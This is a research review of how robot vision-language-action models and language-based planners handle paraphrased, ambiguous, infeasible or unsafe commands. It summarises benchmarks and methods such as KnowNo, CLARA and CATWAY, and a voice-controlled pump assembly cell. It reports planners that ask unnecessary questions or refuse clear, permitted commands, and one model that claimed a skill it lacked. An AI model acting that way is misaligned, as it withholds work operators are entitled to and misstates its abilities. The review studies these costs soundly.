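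On the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeds 97% of the time on ten different tasks in a single scene, so it must be using the command to tell them apart. Hou and Zhao's conclusion that current VLAs largely ignore commands is therefore too strong for this suite. π0.5 seems to have learned each familiar sentence as a label for a whole movement, without learning that "on the stove" is a separate phrase that can apply to a different object.

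### The same task in other words

A model that treats sentences as labels should do worse when an instruction is reworded, even if the task stays the same. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested six released models for this in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*. "Industrial" refers to the models, several of which come from robotics vendors that ship them for deployment. The tasks are all LIBERO tabletop tasks, not factory tasks.

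The researchers ran each model on standard LIBERO and on LIBERO-Para, which rewords the Goal suite's commands by changing the words for the action, the object or both. They did not retrain the models on the new wordings. Each score below is the average of three complete runs.

| Model | Original commands | Paraphrased commands | Status of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 (Unitree) | 97.9% | 82.2% | Near-reproduction |
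| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 75.7% | Awaiting verification |
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA) | 97.9% | 74.3% | Followed the official protocol |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 96.5% | 71.3% | Followed the official protocol |
| Cosmos Policy (NVIDIA) | 97.6% | 70.5% | Awaiting verification |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 51.2% | Followed the official protocol |

The models score within 1.6 points of each other on the original commands but are spread over 31 points on paraphrases, a difference that a buyer comparing standard LIBERO scores would miss. The two highest paraphrase scores are among the less certain results, but the spread is still 23 points among the three models that followed the official protocol. The success rate of FastWAM, which learns from video prediction as well as robot movements, fell by almost half on paraphrases.

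A paraphrase score also depends heavily on who wrote the paraphrases. Another LIBERO variant, LIBERO-Plus, mostly changes conditions such as camera angle and lighting but includes one set of reworded commands. The six models averaged 84% on that set and 71% on LIBERO-Para, and Cosmos Policy ranked second on one and fifth on the other. Object names seem to account for much of the difference between paraphrase tests. OpenVLA-OFT lost about 10 points when Li and colleagues reworded Goal commands but kept every object reference intact, and about 33 points on LIBERO-Para, which also changes the names.

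Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, measured how much a single edit to a command can change a robot model's success rate. On one LIBERO task, π0.5 succeeded every time with "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". Changing "plate" to "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points. One possible reason for the "hot plate" failure is that the phrase contains the name of another common LIBERO object, but Watts and Cui leave the cause open. More ordinary wording doesn't always work better. In one comparison, "fire up the stove" always worked, while "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time.

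These are extreme cases that Watts and Cui deliberately searched for. They had a language model propose phrasings likely to produce different results, then tested each one 50 times in simulation. Wording made a measurable difference only on tasks that π0.5 had trained on, where it had learned to rely on particular words. On those tasks, 44% of the proposed pairs differed significantly in success rate, by at least 18 points. On unfamiliar tasks, the figure was 5%, about what chance alone would produce. Deliberately convoluted commands cut success from 97% to 47% on familiar tasks but made no measurable difference on unfamiliar ones, where success was already only about 50%.

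### Do the studies contradict each other?

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, appear to disagree. They found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted comparatively little when a command used more abstract wording, such as "fruit" for "apple", or named objects that weren't in the scene. Both models reacted strongly to an empty command and especially to reversed directional words, such as "left" for "right".

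They used 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of the Long suite instead of running the robot. They gave the models the same images with the original command and with an altered one, then estimated how much the altered command's effect on each internal layer changed the error in predicting the recorded movement.

Wulff and Cangelosi's test differs from Watts and Cui's in two relevant ways. First, it averages over thousands of moments, which dilutes the few at which a word decides the outcome. Once the gripper is closing on a bowl, almost any wording of the command would produce the same movement, but a wrong movement in the first second can ruin the whole attempt. Second, Wulff and Cangelosi reported the typical effects of changing a word, whereas Watts and Cui searched for the largest ones.

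Results also depend on the suite. Li and colleagues found that π0.5 kept about 61% of its success in the Long suite when given a command for a different task that was impossible in that scene. One would expect a model that often relies on the image to react this weakly to commands that name absent objects.

The models' strong reaction to directional words doesn't show that they understand them. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the movement recorded for the original command, so they could tell that "left" changed the predicted movement, but not whether the arm would have gone left. In LangGap, π0.5 succeeded only 11% of the time when the changed words described where the object was, so a model can react to spatial language and still get it wrong.

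The evidence is also weaker for π0.5 than for GR00T. Wulff and Cangelosi relied mainly on a fast approximation and checked it on some layers against a slower, exact method. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5. For directional words in π0.5, one method found a positive effect and the other a negative one.

The studies are therefore mostly compatible. The words hardly matter when the picture identifies the task, but otherwise the model depends on the wording it saw in training. A model that needs the command doesn't always depend on its exact wording, though. Li and colleagues found that π0.5 needed the command for 67% of its success in the Object suite but lost nothing measurable there when they reworded it.

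### Training on more wordings, or rewriting the command

The most direct remedy is to train on more wordings. Li and colleagues trained the original OpenVLA further on the Spatial suite, using the same demonstrations but 210 phrasings of the ten commands. Before this, rewording cut its success rate from 86% to 48%. Afterwards it succeeded 82% of the time on the original commands and 84% on reworded ones, including rewordings not seen in training. A second copy, given the same amount of extra training on only the original wordings, succeeded 51% of the time on reworded commands. The model trained on varied wordings also failed almost every time when given the wrong task's command, so it hadn't become robust by ignoring language.

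The extra training took about an hour. An alternative without that training, which ran the model on four wordings at once and chose the most typical of the four resulting movements, lowered success from 86% to 69%. The rewordings shared a bias that this selection couldn't remove.

Li and colleagues' paraphrases did not change object references, but a training set can vary those too. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) describes expanding 40 base commands into 800 by changing verbs, object names ("cooktop" for "stove") and politeness. Training on more wordings does not always solve the problem, though. Watts and Cui also tested a version of π0, an older relative of π0.5, that had been trained on rephrased commands, and a single edit could still change its success by as much as 61 points.

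Teaching a model to do different things in the same scene is harder than teaching it synonyms. Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on one of their new tasks and raised its success rate from 4% to 90%. When they trained it on five new tasks and one original task, its success rate on the new ones was 28%. Adding the rest of the 40 original tasks lowered that rate to 4%, because the familiar data swamped the new examples.

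Watts and Cui left the model unchanged and rewrote the commands instead. They derived their rewriting rules in stages:

1. A model that handles images and text wrote many rephrasings of a set of training tasks.
2. The robot model attempted the tasks with each phrasing in simulation, and its success rate became that phrasing's score. For some π0 tasks without a simulator, the researchers scored phrasings by how far the predicted gripper movement departed from a recorded human demonstration.
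3. A group of language-model agents studied the scores. Three proposed rules, one criticised them, and one combined the results into a list of 10 to 20, such as keeping "plate" and never replacing it with "dish".
4. When a new command arrived, another language model rewrote it once according to the rules, before the robot moved.

The test tasks had contributed no evidence for the rules. For π0.5 on familiar LIBERO tasks, the rules raised success from 93.6% to 97.8%, averaged over three separately derived sets of rules, and removed about two thirds of the failures. On unfamiliar tasks they made no difference. Most of the improvement came from a few repairs. Changing "hot plate" or "burner" to "stove" added 45 points on commands that used those words, but only about 9 of the 200 test commands did. For π0 on a different set of simulated tasks, the rules raised success from only about a quarter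 of attempts to around 30%, a relative gain of 16% to 27%.

Rewriting could be risky in a factory. Replacing "dish" with "plate" is harmless if only one object on the table fits either word. In the bolt cell, a similar rule that replaced "stud" with "bolt" would turn a correct command into a wrong one whenever M8 studs lay beside M8 bolts. The instructor wouldn't know, because Watts and Cui's system sends the rewritten sentence straight to the robot model. Showing it to the instructor first would be an easy safeguard. Rewriting takes roughly 4 to 20 seconds, depending on the language model, which is tolerable at a changeover but long for someone holding the other end of a part.

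### Changing how the model handles the command

Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that models often retain the meaning of a reworded command but fail to turn it into the right movement. They compared the movement a model predicted for each reworded Goal command with the movements it predicted for all ten original commands. The closest match was the correct task 68% of the time for VLA-Adapter, a small VLA, and 94% of the time for π0.5, against 10% by chance.

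In a further test on VLA-Adapter, they gave the model a reworded command and, just before its last processing stage, inserted the language signal that the original wording had produced. Success rose from 60% to 96%. They traced the problem to the way the model encodes the command together with the current camera image, which shifts the signal whenever the wording or the scene changes.

Their method, re-binding, therefore encodes the command separately, using a text model called T5 that receives no images. T5's output enters the robot model at the point where language, vision and the arm's position are combined. The robot model's own language input receives the fixed sentence "perform the task" instead of the command. Yin and Zhang then discard the part that generates movements and train a new one from scratch, using only the original commands.

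On LIBERO-Para, replacing the original command input with T5 raised VLA-Adapter's success rate from 47% to 71% and that of SmolVLA, another small model, from 4% to 49%. Adding T5 to VLA-Adapter while leaving the original command in place barely changed its success rate, because the model kept following the old input. π0.5 already handled paraphrases fairly well, so it kept its own command input alongside T5, and its success rate rose only from 74% to 76%.

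They also ran a small pilot on a real arm, with six tasks that used the same four objects. The unmodified VLA-Adapter made the same movement whatever the command and never succeeded. With re-binding, it succeeded 50% of the time on the original wordings and 40% on new ones. That is a clear improvement, but a failure rate of 50% or more is far too high for a production line.

Yin and Zhang present their method as an alternative to demanding training on more language. Li and colleagues needed only an hour of extra training, which weakens that argument, at least for a small set of tasks. It is unclear which remedy works better, because Li and colleagues used milder paraphrases than those in LIBERO-Para and tested different models.

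Another approach is to have the model predict images as well as movements. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynin-Robotics*, trained one model to do both. Before acting, it can generate an image of the finished scene and use it to guide its movements. It can also predict the next camera view while choosing a movement. The study compared these options on two simulated tasks, picking a specified fruit and putting a flower in a vase, using both direct commands and indirect ones that described the object instead of naming it.

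| What the model predicts besides the movement | Success, direct commands | Success, indirect commands |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 41.4% |
| Picture of the finished scene | 45.6% | 38.2% |
| Next camera view | 46.4% | 40.5% |
| Both | 49.6% | 47.3% |

The goal picture alone made the robot worse at following indirect commands, and it helped only when combined with the prediction of the next view. A picture based on a misread command might commit the arm to the wrong result, but the experiment didn't test this. The differences are only a few points on two tasks, so they are weak evidence for any particular design.

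Lee and colleagues' trials on a real arm show more clearly how models use words. The robot stacked four coloured cubes, either in any order or in one set by the command. Cosmos Policy succeeded 67.5% of the time when the order was free and 42.0% when the command set it. Lee and colleagues' model went from 62.0% to 68.5%, and π0.5 stayed at about 64%. Cosmos Policy stacked cubes as well as its rivals when the order was free, so its trouble was probably with following the order in the command. The tests used one arm in one workspace, and Ralls reports in *Picturing the outcome may help robots follow instructions* that the team thinks factory use would first require much broader trials, with more kinds of objects, jobs and locations.

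### What simulation leaves out

LIBERO uses objects such as bowls, bottles and drawers, which are much easier to tell apart than an M6 bolt and an M8. A model could follow every word of a LIBERO command and still be unable to pick out the right bolt. Wang and colleagues caution that their results don't validate industrial deployment, performance with real sensing and contact, or safety.

Benchmark commands are typed, so they don't include shop-floor noise or speech-recognition errors, such as "one" transcribed as "nine". The nearest substitutes are typing errors and changes in capitalisation, which lowered the original OpenVLA's score by 29 points in Li and colleagues' tests. Watts and Cui found that changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised π0's success by 44 points on one task, so even a speech recogniser that gets every word right could cause failures by capitalising a product name.

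Language models write most of the paraphrases. Watts and Cui also collected 392 requests from 37 people aged 11 to 85, who watched a video of each finished task and worded it as they would for a child, an adult and a robot. On these requests, π0 succeeded 23% of the time, slightly less often than on rephrasings written by a language model. But these people were acquaintances of the researchers and had seen the result, whereas an operator has other work to do and hasn't seen it yet. In these benchmarks the robot also gets only one command before it acts, so the instructor can't say "no, the longer one" when it goes wrong, and the robot can't ask which one was meant.

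The benchmarks also provide little evidence about commands with more than one meaning. Watts and Cui discarded comparisons in which the phrase that did worse could have referred to several objects in the scene, since the failure might not reflect a problem with the wording. This makes the experiment cleaner, but it excludes requests like "a bolt" in a cell with three kinds of bolt.

Finally, a success rate counts every failure the same. A robot that misses the bowl by a centimetre scores zero, and so does one that swings into the space where a person would be standing. Wang and colleagues warn that their scores don't account for how severe collisions are or whether people are present, and that nobody should use them to justify unsupervised operation. A success rate also leaves out the time an instructor spends finding an M6 in the wrong tray, and the consequences if nobody finds it before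 the product ships.

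## Tests on written commands: when to act, ask or refuse

A simulated robot that gets an unclear command in LIBERO can only guess, but a robot in the bolt cell could also ask "Which size?" or decline. Researchers who study that choice usually test a language model without a robot. They give the model a written description of the scene (bins of M6, M8 and M10 bolts, a row of numbered trays) and a typed command, then score its decision.

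Tests without a robot arm are cheap and allow close comparisons. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen commands that differ at a single point. In one pair, the robot has to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug", and the scene description lists a ceramic mug and a glass one. A good planner asks which mug to use only when given the second command.

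### Keeping every action that might be right

Much of this work starts from KnowNo, a method from Princeton University and Google DeepMind. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction, a statistical technique that replaces a single answer with a set of answers. The set is large enough to contain the right answer at a rate the user chooses. For a target of 85%, it works like this:

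1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring whole sentences works badly because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.
3. Before deployment, the researchers collect 400 example scenarios and mark the right option in each. They give every example a penalty of 1 minus the score of its right option, sort the penalties from smallest to largest, and take the 341st (85% of 401, rounded up).
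4. The threshold is 1 minus that penalty. For a new command, the robot keeps every option that scores at least as high as the threshold. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose the 341st penalty is 0.82, so the threshold is 0.18. For "Put a bolt in tray 1", the model might give 0.55 to an M8, 0.30 to an M6, 0.08 to an M10 and the rest to the other two options. The M8 and the M6 score above the threshold, so the robot asks, "M6 or M8?"

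In 341 of the 400 examples, the right option scored at or above the threshold. If new commands come from the same mix as the examples, the right option should pass at least 85% of the time. The person then picks it from the list, so the robot should also finish at least 85% of tasks. Ren and colleagues set a slightly stricter threshold, because one based on an unlucky sample of 400 could miss the target.

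The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, but the robot then has to ask the instructor for help more often. GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E, yet 87% of its plans were correct, which met the 85% target. The robot asked for help on 86% of commands with GPT-3.5, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

Even a robot with a good model can ask for help often when the commands are hard. In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food, and the context revealed only some of the person's preferences. The target was for 75% of plans to be correct, and 76% were, compared with 41% for a robot that never asked. But the arm asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

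### What breaks the guarantee

Ren and colleagues state three conditions: the text must describe every relevant object, the arm must be able to carry out the chosen step, and the person must answer truthfully. In their office-kitchen trials, 87% of plans were correct but the robot completed only 76% of tasks. If the right bolt is hidden and the camera's object list omits its bin, the first condition fails. The only option that covers the bolt is then "an option not listed here", which the text gives the model little basis for favouring.

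The mix of commands must also stay the same. If a cell calibrated on bolts switches to cable clips, the 85% no longer applies. Labelling 400 new examples took about 1.5 hours for single-step commands and 4 hours for multi-step ones, which is a lot for a line that changes products every day. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes a planner for use with such sets, also needs sample missions with correct plans attached. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) partly addresses this by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new prompts, which brought results closer to the target on a question-answering benchmark. The method needs new prompts, but they don't have to be labelled.

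The guarantee is also an average over all commands. If one command in ten asks for "a bolt" and the robot gets every one of those wrong, it can still meet an 85% target. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives an example from outside robotics. When language models were shown other models unanimously giving a wrong answer, the prediction sets contained the right answer 74% of the time instead of 90%. For one group of low-confidence questions the rate fell from 87% to 47%, a drop that was barely visible in the overall average.

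Like the success rates in simulation, KnowNo's target also counts every failure equally, however much harm it does.

### Telling ambiguous from infeasible

KnowNo's robot can only act or ask, so it has no way to refuse a command it cannot carry out, such as fetching an M12 bolt from a cell that has none. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) sorts commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible. Its software gives a language model the same command 15 times, varying the worked examples in the prompt and the order in which objects are listed. If the model responds to "pick a block" by choosing a yellow block on one run and a red one on the next, the software treats the command as uncertain. It then asks the model whether the task is within the robot's abilities. If the answer is yes, the software labels the command ambiguous and the model writes a clarifying question; otherwise, it labels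 the command infeasible.

Park and colleagues set the cut-off so that 80% of clear commands fell below it, which means the software would wrongly treat about one clear command in five as uncertain. On a test set of about 5,200 commands, the best of three models classified 71% correctly. In one failure, a cleaning robot that could only clean and wipe was told to "organize the desk". The test set labels this command infeasible, but the model answered that the robot could do it and proposed an "organize" skill that did not exist.

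CLARA also treats a command as ambiguous when the object is only out of view, so it asks the instructor a question when it could have moved the camera.

These results come from 2023 models. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) wrote new commands for a factory cell and a delivery robot, and small 2026 models chose the right one of four classes 93% to 99% of the time. The scores aren't directly comparable because the test sets differ, but classifying short written commands is clearly much less of an obstacle than it was. Deciding what a robot should do when doubt remains is harder.

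### Putting a cost on each mistake

CATWAY is a decision step that runs before the robot acts. Derner, at the Czech Technical University in Prague, distinguishes four kinds of command: clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe. A clear command is feasible and permitted, and has only one acceptable reading. Derner's example of an ambiguous command is "Put a bolt in tray 1" in a cell with three types of bolt. An unsafe command breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without the authority to give it. The source of a command matters because a robot shouldn't obey a passing visitor or text that its camera reads on a label.

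The robot can execute, ask or refuse, and each combination of action and condition has a cost, or loss:

| Robot's action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The penalties are scaled so that one unnecessary question counts as 1. Asking about an unsafe command counts as 2 because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out. Derner presents the numbers as preferences, which each operator can change.

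The software estimates the probability of each condition, multiplies it by the loss, adds up each row and takes the action with the lowest total. Suppose the scene description mentions that the last five trays took M8s, so the software leans towards treating "Put a bolt in tray 1" as clear. It gives 0.70 to clear, 0.25 to ambiguous, 0.03 to infeasible and 0.02 to unsafe. The expected losses are:

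- Execute: 0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.03 × 3 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.74
- Ask: 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.03 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.77
- Refuse: 0.70 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.03 × 0 + 0.02 × 0 = 3.55

The robot asks even though the command is probably clear. If the only doubt is whether the command is clear or ambiguous, the robot executes it once the probability that it is clear exceeds five sixths, or about 83%.

If the instructor is holding a part in place, an interruption is more disruptive. Doubling the whole "ask" row raises the loss from asking to 1.54, and the robot still asks. Tripling it raises that loss to 2.31, which is more than the 1.74 from executing, so the robot fetches a bolt without asking. The switch comes at about 2.3 times the original loss. With the row still tripled, the robot asks again if the probability that the command is unsafe rises from 0.02 to 0.06 and the probability that it is clear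 falls by the same amount, because the loss is then 2.54 from executing and 2.43 from asking.

Derner's table gives no penalty for a question about a command that really is ambiguous, although that question also takes the instructor's time. If every question carries the same penalty and always leads to the right action, the robot should ask whenever that penalty is less than 1.74, the expected loss from executing.

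The loss of 20 for carrying out an unsafe command looks too low for a factory. It treats one unsafe movement as equal to 20 unnecessary questions, and lets the robot carry out an otherwise clear command that has up to a 5% chance of being unsafe. Derner also tried a loss of 100, which lowers that limit to about 1%. Much larger losses would require the software to distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from one in 1,000, and a few hundred example commands are too few for that. The method is better suited to weighing questions against mistakes such as picking the wrong bolt than to preventing injuries. Preventing injuries requires limits on the arm that apply whatever the language software decides.

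### Where the probabilities come from

The calculation needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the commands rated 70% clear are in fact clear. Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities of their answers, so Derner estimates them by asking the model repeatedly. The model classifies the command ten times, with the four conditions in an order that varies from command to command. It then rates the command's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1 in an eleventh answer. A logistic regression, a standard statistical formula fitted to 432 labelled household commands, combines the ten classifications and three ratings into four probabilities.

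Depending on the model, all ten votes agreed on 74% to 98% of the household commands. Ten votes for "clear" don't make it certain, so the software adds a small constant to each condition's count. If the constant is 0.5, "clear" gets an estimated probability of 10.5/12, or 0.875, and each of the other conditions gets about 0.042. The expected penalty is then 28 × 0.042, or about 1.17, for executing and exactly 1 for asking, so the robot asks even though all ten votes were for "clear". With a constant of 0.4, the expected penalty for executing is 0.97, so the robot acts.

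The tipping point is 5/12, or about 0.417. For two of the six model set-ups, the constant that best fitted the household data was above it, and a robot that used only the votes never executed a clear command in any test. One of these set-ups was Google's Gemma 4 without a reasoning step. In the factory and delivery tests, it voted unanimously for "clear" 42 times and was right every time, but the robot would have asked an unnecessary question each time, a problem that adding the three ratings fixed.

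### Results on household and factory commands

Derner tested three small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4, each with and without a short reasoning step. Derner fitted CATWAY on household commands, then tested it unchanged on 441 other household commands and on three kinds of robot it had not been fitted to.

The first was a production cell, a fenced assembly area with a collaborative arm and ten safety rules on matters such as payload, torque and speed when a person is present. Derner used clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe versions of each of 25 tasks. The second was an indoor delivery robot with 25 tasks of the same design. The third, TRUST-NAV, had 198 smart-home navigation commands by other researchers. The table shows the mean loss per command over the six set-ups, with the production cell and delivery robot combined.

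| Method | Model answers per command | Household | Production cell and delivery robot | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal prediction on the ten votes | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Model writes a plan, with no check | 1 | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
| Prompt that asks for "execute", "ask" or "refuse" | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

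On household commands, CATWAY's loss of 0.28 is equivalent to slightly more than one unnecessary question for every four commands. The three single-answer methods lost 0.57 to 0.83, and CATWAY was significantly better in all 18 comparisons with them (three methods on six set-ups). It was significantly better in 9 of 18 comparisons on the production cell and delivery robot together, and in 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. It was never significantly worse.

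The factory evidence is weaker than the combined figure suggests. On the production cell alone, CATWAY had the lower loss in 15 of 18 comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Derner notes that with 25 tasks per robot, the test can detect only large differences. The comparison also favours CATWAY somewhat, because the single-answer methods had no labelled examples to learn from.

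One version of KnowNo's technique applied conformal prediction to the four conditions instead of to candidate actions. Fitted to the same examples as CATWAY, it did about as well outside the household set. For a factory that can't label its own commands, using either method matters more than which one it uses. Telling the model the losses worked nearly as well for several of the set-ups that reasoned before answering, and it needed one answer per command instead of eleven.

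CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe commands in any set-up. It refused almost all of them immediately. It asked about the few others, then refused them even after a scripted person insisted, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." Zero out of 142 is consistent with a true execution rate of up to about 2%. Several simpler methods also executed none.

CATWAY was also more cautious with harmless commands, executing 72% of the clear household commands, against 92% for the plain prompt. Instructors who get a question or a refusal for more than a quarter of their clear commands may start to answer without thinking, a risk the loss table doesn't include. Derner suggests tracking how often operators confirm a command unchanged after a question, since a rising rate would mean the robot is asking too many questions.

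### Detecting ambiguity in a scene

AmbiK counts a command as ambiguous only if a wrong choice could have undesirable consequences, and it sorts ambiguous commands by what would resolve the ambiguity. A robot should always ask about personal preferences, such as which mug to use. It should rarely ask about common sense, such as whether to wash vegetables before making a salad. An obvious question is more forgivable when the choice affects safety. Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo, two related methods and two simple baselines on models up to GPT-4, and all five struggled. They concluded that the probabilities a model assigns to its answers are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty, which supports Derner's use of several signals.

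Most of these tests describe the scene in words, but Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, used scans of 703 real rooms. They asked models whether each of about 22,000 commands had a single meaning in its room. Three people had to agree on every label. Without special training, ten existing models scored between 48% and 64%, where guessing would give about 50%. Some labelled almost every command unambiguous. One of these recognised 98% of the unambiguous commands but only 3% of those with several matching objects. Another model recognised 90% of the commands with several matching objects but only 21% of the unambiguous ones.

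Ding and colleagues' own system, AmbiVer, first finds the objects that match the command, merges duplicate views so that it doesn't count one chair twice, and draws a map of the room from above. A model that handles images and text then evaluates this evidence. AmbiVer scored 66% on the full benchmark. On a held-out portion, it scored 85%, compared with 77% to 83% for the ten existing models after they were trained on the benchmark. Whether "Pick up the chair" is ambiguous depends on how many chairs there are, and accuracy fell to 54% when the researchers removed all the images and left only the command.

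A misread command in surgery can injure a patient. In *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025), a language model rated each command's ambiguity from 0 to 10 under five prompts, including one each for unclear wording, missing context and safety risks. The software combined the ratings by conformal prediction, calibrated on 40 labelled commands. On a test set of 40, it was right 70% of the time with Llama 3.2 and 82.5% with Gemma 3. Both models caught only three of the five ambiguities critical to safety. The labels count the vague command "Adjust the position slightly" as ambiguous.

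These accuracy figures overstate how useful the detectors would be at a workbench, because about half the test commands were ambiguous. Gemma 3 caught 17 of 20 ambiguous commands and wrongly flagged 4 of 20 clear ones. If one command in ten were ambiguous, out of 100 commands it would catch 8 or 9 of the 10 ambiguous ones and flag 18 of the 90 clear ones, so about two thirds of the robot's questions would be unnecessary.

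### Why a well-formed command can be wrong

Huo and colleagues took another approach, using a rule-based checker to control the form of the model's output. If the output breaks the rules, the software sends the model its previous answer and the error message and asks again, up to a limit. If the retries fail, the software returns an empty list of actions, so the robot does nothing. Their commands came from HuRIC, a public collection of commands to robots.

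This makes malformed commands fairly harmless, but over a third of the outputs that passed the check still differed from the reference answer. The researchers give an example of how this can happen. For "take the laptop and the book on the table on the couch", the reference entry has the robot bring the laptop to the couch and omits the book. Another sample output, apparently for the same sentence, has the robot pick up the laptop and bring the book to the couch. Both are well formed, but the speaker may have meant something else.

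Stricter rules could even make matters worse in the bolt cell. If the format requires a thread size and accepts only M6, M8 or M10, the model has to choose one even when the instructor gave none. A safer format would also accept "not stated", and the robot would ask for the size whenever that value appeared.

Stoyanchev and colleagues measured a similar gap with their simulated household robot. They tested models on 484 commands with recorded correct plans, and counted a generated plan as correct only if it had the same actions on the same objects. Choosing the wrong one of two potatoes was an error. With five similar past commands in the prompt, a small GPT-5 model got 67% of the plans exactly right and a small open model got 59%. When the user was trying to recover from a failed action, the scores were 42% and 33%. The study tested how well the models interpreted commands, not whether they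 detected ambiguity. The robot had no action for asking the user a question, so if a command could refer to either of two potatoes, the model had to pick one.

As examples, five similar past commands worked at least as well as 40 that the researchers drew at random from the same type of situation, so a factory might get more from a log of its own corrected commands than from a large general collection.

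### What a written scene leaves out

Text-only tests rely on a correct description of the scene. Derner's descriptions of the production cell state that they list every object and ability, so a model can infer that an unlisted M12 doesn't exist. In a real cell, a camera has to produce that list, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't reason about objects its detector missed. Ren and colleagues propose including the camera's uncertainty in the calibration.

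Most of these tests also remove the history that people use to understand each other. In AmbiK, "Put the cup on the kitchen table" is ambiguous whenever there are several cups, even if the person has just asked for the ceramic one. Ivanova and colleagues left out this history so that every method would face the same problem, and they argue for measuring the language model separately from the rest of the robot. This design is reasonable for comparing methods, but the results probably overstate how often a robot with a good memory would need to ask.

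The people in the tests are unusually cooperative. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that they always choose the right option, and Derner's scripted person always gives a usable answer. Derner acknowledges that real replies can be partial, wrong or ambiguous. For example, an instructor asked "M6 or M8?" over the noise of a press may just say "yes".

The commands are a further limitation. Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the production-cell commands, and the models tested included Claude Haiku 5.5, from the same family. Derner checked the commands without seeing the intended labels and agreed with the labels on 99 of 100, but accepts that a second checker and independently written commands would be better. Huo and colleagues want a collection of industrial commands, partly because polite requests in HuRIC led their model to reply as if in conversation. Davila and colleagues say that their 40 commands are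 too few for firm conclusions about each type of ambiguity.

Derner's tests did not move a robot arm, and Derner chose the loss assigned to each kind of mistake. Derner proposes carrying out the plans in a simulator of the production cell, with replies from real users, and asking operators how serious each kind of mistake is for them.

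## Prototype assembly cells that take spoken commands

Engineers at several universities have built prototype assembly cells that take spoken commands and tried them on manufacturing tasks. When a cell misinterprets a command, its robot arm moves to the wrong place or stops in the middle of a job. One of the best documented cells is the Tampere voice-controlled arm, which Parikka and Pieters used to help a person assemble an industrial pump.

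Speech recognition and the language model shared a single gaming graphics card with 10 GB of memory. Parikka and Pieters wanted software that a factory could run on its own computers, since firms may worry about data security and slow replies from an outside service. That limited them to a small language model, StarCoder2, with 15 billion parameters, which they had to compress to fit on the card.

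### Assembling the pump

The trial covered the last step of the assembly, fitting the top cover and fastening it with four screws. The instructor asked for "a full inspection". The arm moved above the pump, looked for parts and bolts, and announced, "Cover not found, everything secured." The instructor put the cover on and said "Check again", and the robot reported that only the bolts were missing. With both hands on the pump, the instructor moved the arm out of the way by saying "30cm to the left", then had it pick up the big bolt and hand it over. They finished the job after two more inspections, with corrections after each.

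The announcement "Cover not found, everything secured" is confusing when a pump has no cover. The inspection checks parts and bolts separately, and the bolt check probably found nothing wrong because there were no bolt holes to inspect yet. An instructor who heard only the second half could think the pump was finished.

The instructor had taught the inspection routine by voice, using three commands. The first sent the arm to a point 30 centimetres above the pump, and the other two, "Check parts" and "Check bolts", called routines from earlier lessons. For each command, the system saved the language model's generated code with a name and a hint, and it included an example of the new routine in every later prompt. The saved code stays the same between runs, and a programmer can open the file and correct it. The language model then only has to pick the right routine, which leaves much less room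 for misinterpretation than writing new code each time. Parikka and Pieters suggest letting a simpler, more robust voice system trigger the saved routines and keeping the language model mainly for teaching.

The disadvantage is that a flaw in one routine carries over to every routine that calls it. The handover routine, which the researchers wrote by hand, moves the gripper to a fixed position, announces that it will release in two seconds, and then opens. It doesn't check whether anyone has hold of the part. A person handing over a bolt waits to feel the other person take it, which is the kind of evidence of understanding Clark and Brennan describe.

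### Eleven failures in fifty commands

The pump assembly demonstration was a single successful run. In a separate test of the generated code, 39 of 50 commands succeeded, or 78%. Most commands took less than 1.5 seconds, and the slowest success took just over 4, not counting speech recognition. The 50 commands weren't a random sample of what instructors say, since they mix movements such as "Rotate 33 degrees clockwise" with questions such as the cube root of three. If they had been a random sample, the true success rate would probably lie between about 65% and 87%.

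Some of these failures would be much more dangerous than others. When told to "press the red button", the language model called a function that didn't exist, which would have switched on one of the robot's electrical outputs. The system could already find objects and move the arm, so it had what it needed to push the button. Comparing each call with a list of existing functions would easily catch this kind of error before anything moves. Huo and colleagues' rule-based checker works on a similar principle.

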